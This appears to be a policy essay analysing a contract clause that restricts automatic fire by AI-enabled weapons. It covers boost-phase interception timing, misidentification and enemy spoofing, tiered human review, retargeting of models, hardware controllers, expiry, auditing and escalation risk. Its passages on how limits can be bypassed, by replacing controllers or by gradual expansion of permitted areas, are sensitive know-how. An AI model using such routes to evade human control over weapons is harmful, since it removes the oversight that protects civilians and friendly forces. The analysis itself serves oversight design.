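In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors that could hit missiles while their engines are still burning, and they became part of the plans for Golden Dome. The burn is the best time to hit an intercontinental missile, because the exhaust is bright and the missile hasn't yet released any warheads or decoys. In a solid-fuelled missile it lasts about three minutes. Suppose detection and tracking take 45 seconds and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive:

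time for review = 180 − 45 − 120 = 15 seconds

The captain of USS Mason said he had that much time at most. It is enough for one prepared person to approve one shot, but not to review twenty missiles one by one.

During those first seconds the defenders may not know whether the rocket is a missile or where it is going. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into orbit every year, some with astronauts aboard, and armed forces regularly test missiles. In peacetime every launch the system detects is one of these, so any automatic shot would be a mistake. That undercuts Michael's claim that automatic fire in space carries little risk.

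The clause therefore requires human approval to intercept a missile while it is climbing. An officer could approve intercepting a whole salvo with one decision if the launches come from known missile bases during a declared war. Later in the flight, once the missile's course is clear, the exception might apply if a government may name the whole United States as the protected place. The clause's wording doesn't prevent that, so a careful contract would need to limit the size of the protected place.

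### When the label is wrong

If the system misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile, as happened in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, it will treat a forbidden target as an allowed one. No wording can prevent this. Enemies will also try to cause such errors. The ICRC cites hacking, spoofing and deception as reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Tests without such interference will therefore overstate how reliable a system is in combat.

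One reply is to allow automatic fire only when the evidence is strong and to send doubtful tracks to a person. Suppose a raid produces 1,000 tracks, 990 of them threats and 10 friendly aircraft.

| | Threats | Friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence: automatic fire | 900 | 1 |
| Weak evidence: a person decides | 90 | 9 |

The reviewer now has 99 tracks to check instead of 1,000, including nine of the ten friendly aircraft. If the reviewer recognises six of those nine, the defence shoots down four friendly aircraft instead of ten.

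The remaining problem is the friendly aircraft in the top row. Some false tracks look more convincing than real ones, as Echo Battery's did the night its missiles hit the F/A-18. The limit in the contract can exclude the systems that do this most often in independent tests, but those tests can't predict how often an inventive enemy will cause it in later use.

The clause also leaves a gap when a model only labels tracks and a soldier approves each shot. That approval satisfies the main rule, so the model doesn't need the exception or the tests that come with it. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also excludes such decision-support tools. A developer could close most of the gap by requiring the same tests for any model whose labels a crew uses to decide whether to fire.

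### Other targets and larger areas

Developers can often retrain software that detects drones in the sky to detect trucks on a road. The Phalanx began as a defence against missiles and aircraft, and the Navy later gave it a mode for use against small boats, which carry people. Sometimes the change doesn't require new software. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone as able to carry out an entire attack by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike. The drone remains semi-autonomous mostly because of procedure and settings.

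A developer can limit the weapon's modes with a separate controller that the model cannot change. The controller could reject any target on the ground or beyond the permitted distance. This would prevent most accidents, since a model that mistakes a truck for a drone could not make the weapon fire at it. The contract could also require new permission for each new type of target. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks (the GGE on LAWS) includes a similar call for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a system selects and engages targets.

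None of this stops a government that decides to break the agreement, because its engineers can replace the controller. Physical limits last longer. For example, a launcher whose interceptors carry no explosive and can only ram light drones is a poor weapon against an armoured vehicle, but it can still hurt people.

The protected area can also grow through steps that each look reasonable. If a base extends the permitted distance by 15% at each yearly renewal, the distance doubles in five years and the area quadruples. If the exception covers moving platforms, an army could use it to shield tanks that are invading a neighbour, as long as the weapon fires only at incoming drones. A developer concerned about reliability may accept this, but one that doesn't want to support an offensive needs a different rule.

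Expiry dates counter the gradual growth of the exception. Each renewal should start from the original limits and require new evidence for any extension beyond them, including extensions granted before.

When a permission expires, the armed forces should have to stop installing the model in more weapons and replace the ones in service by a deadline. Expiry should not disable a weapon during a raid, because that would make the expiry date a way to turn weapons off remotely. This is a weaker deterrent than disabling weapons, but it does not leave soldiers undefended because of a paperwork delay.

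### Use that the developer cannot see

Contract limits on how a buyer uses a product are common, and the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls them "entirely ordinary procedure for defense contracts". Here, unusually, the supplier cannot inspect how the product is used. Even a published investigation may not establish what a weapon did. A 2021 UN report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used without a data link to an operator against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, but its maker disputes this.

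Auditors with security clearances could examine the records that the clause requires, then tell the developer only whether the military had kept to the conditions. They could miss violations if they read only a sample. If four of a system's 200 automatic engagements break the rules, auditors who read the records of 30 chosen at random have a 48% chance of finding at least one violation. Reading 100 raises the chance to 94%.

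Auditors could do better by having a computer check every record for the distance, the time and whether an operator was logged in. Whether the target was uncrewed is harder to check, because the record contains only the system's own classification. The auditors would have to compare it with flight logs, reports of missing aircraft and wreckage, and some of that evidence may be on the seabed.

Company engineers deployed with the military could also look for violations, but they have reasons not to report a unit they are helping. Auditors from a separate inspectorate would be more independent, though they might know less about how the model fails.

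If the auditors found a violation, ending the contract would be slow and drastic. Rosen, of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, recounts that the Pentagon allowed six months when it decided to stop using Anthropic's products. A better remedy would be to suspend the automatic mode and require a person to approve each shot until the military had corrected the problem. But the military would have to carry out the suspension, because current White House policy does not let a company disable a system that troops depend on.

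The developer's oversight therefore depends on the buyer agreeing to the audit and acting on the result. In the United States, the government can refuse, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, if it stands, allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier for insisting on terms like these.

### When an interception escalates a crisis

Shooting down an uncrewed object kills nobody aboard, but it can still bring two countries close to war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said a pilot aboard would have made a big difference. The incident supports limiting automatic fire to uncrewed targets, but that limit does not remove the risk of escalation.

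The clause would have required approval to shoot down that drone, because it was watching, not attacking. Stray drones are a harder case for it. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some down. If one had drifted towards a base with an automatic defence, software could have fired NATO's first shot of the night before any government had decided whether the incursion was an attack.

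A developer could require a senior commander to declare that an attack is under way before anyone enables automatic fire. The attack on the frigate USS Stark shows the danger of waiting for a declaration. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, although Iraq and the United States were not at war. The crew had not set the ship's Phalanx to fire automatically, and 37 sailors died.

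The risk of escalation depends largely on where the interception happens. A gun that destroys a missile two seconds from a ship gives the attacker little new reason to retaliate, so the crew should not need a declaration to enable it. An interceptor that hits a rocket over another country's territory may have destroyed a satellite launcher or a test missile. For weapons that reach that far, requiring a declaration would be worth the delay, even though the declaration may come too late to stop the first missile.
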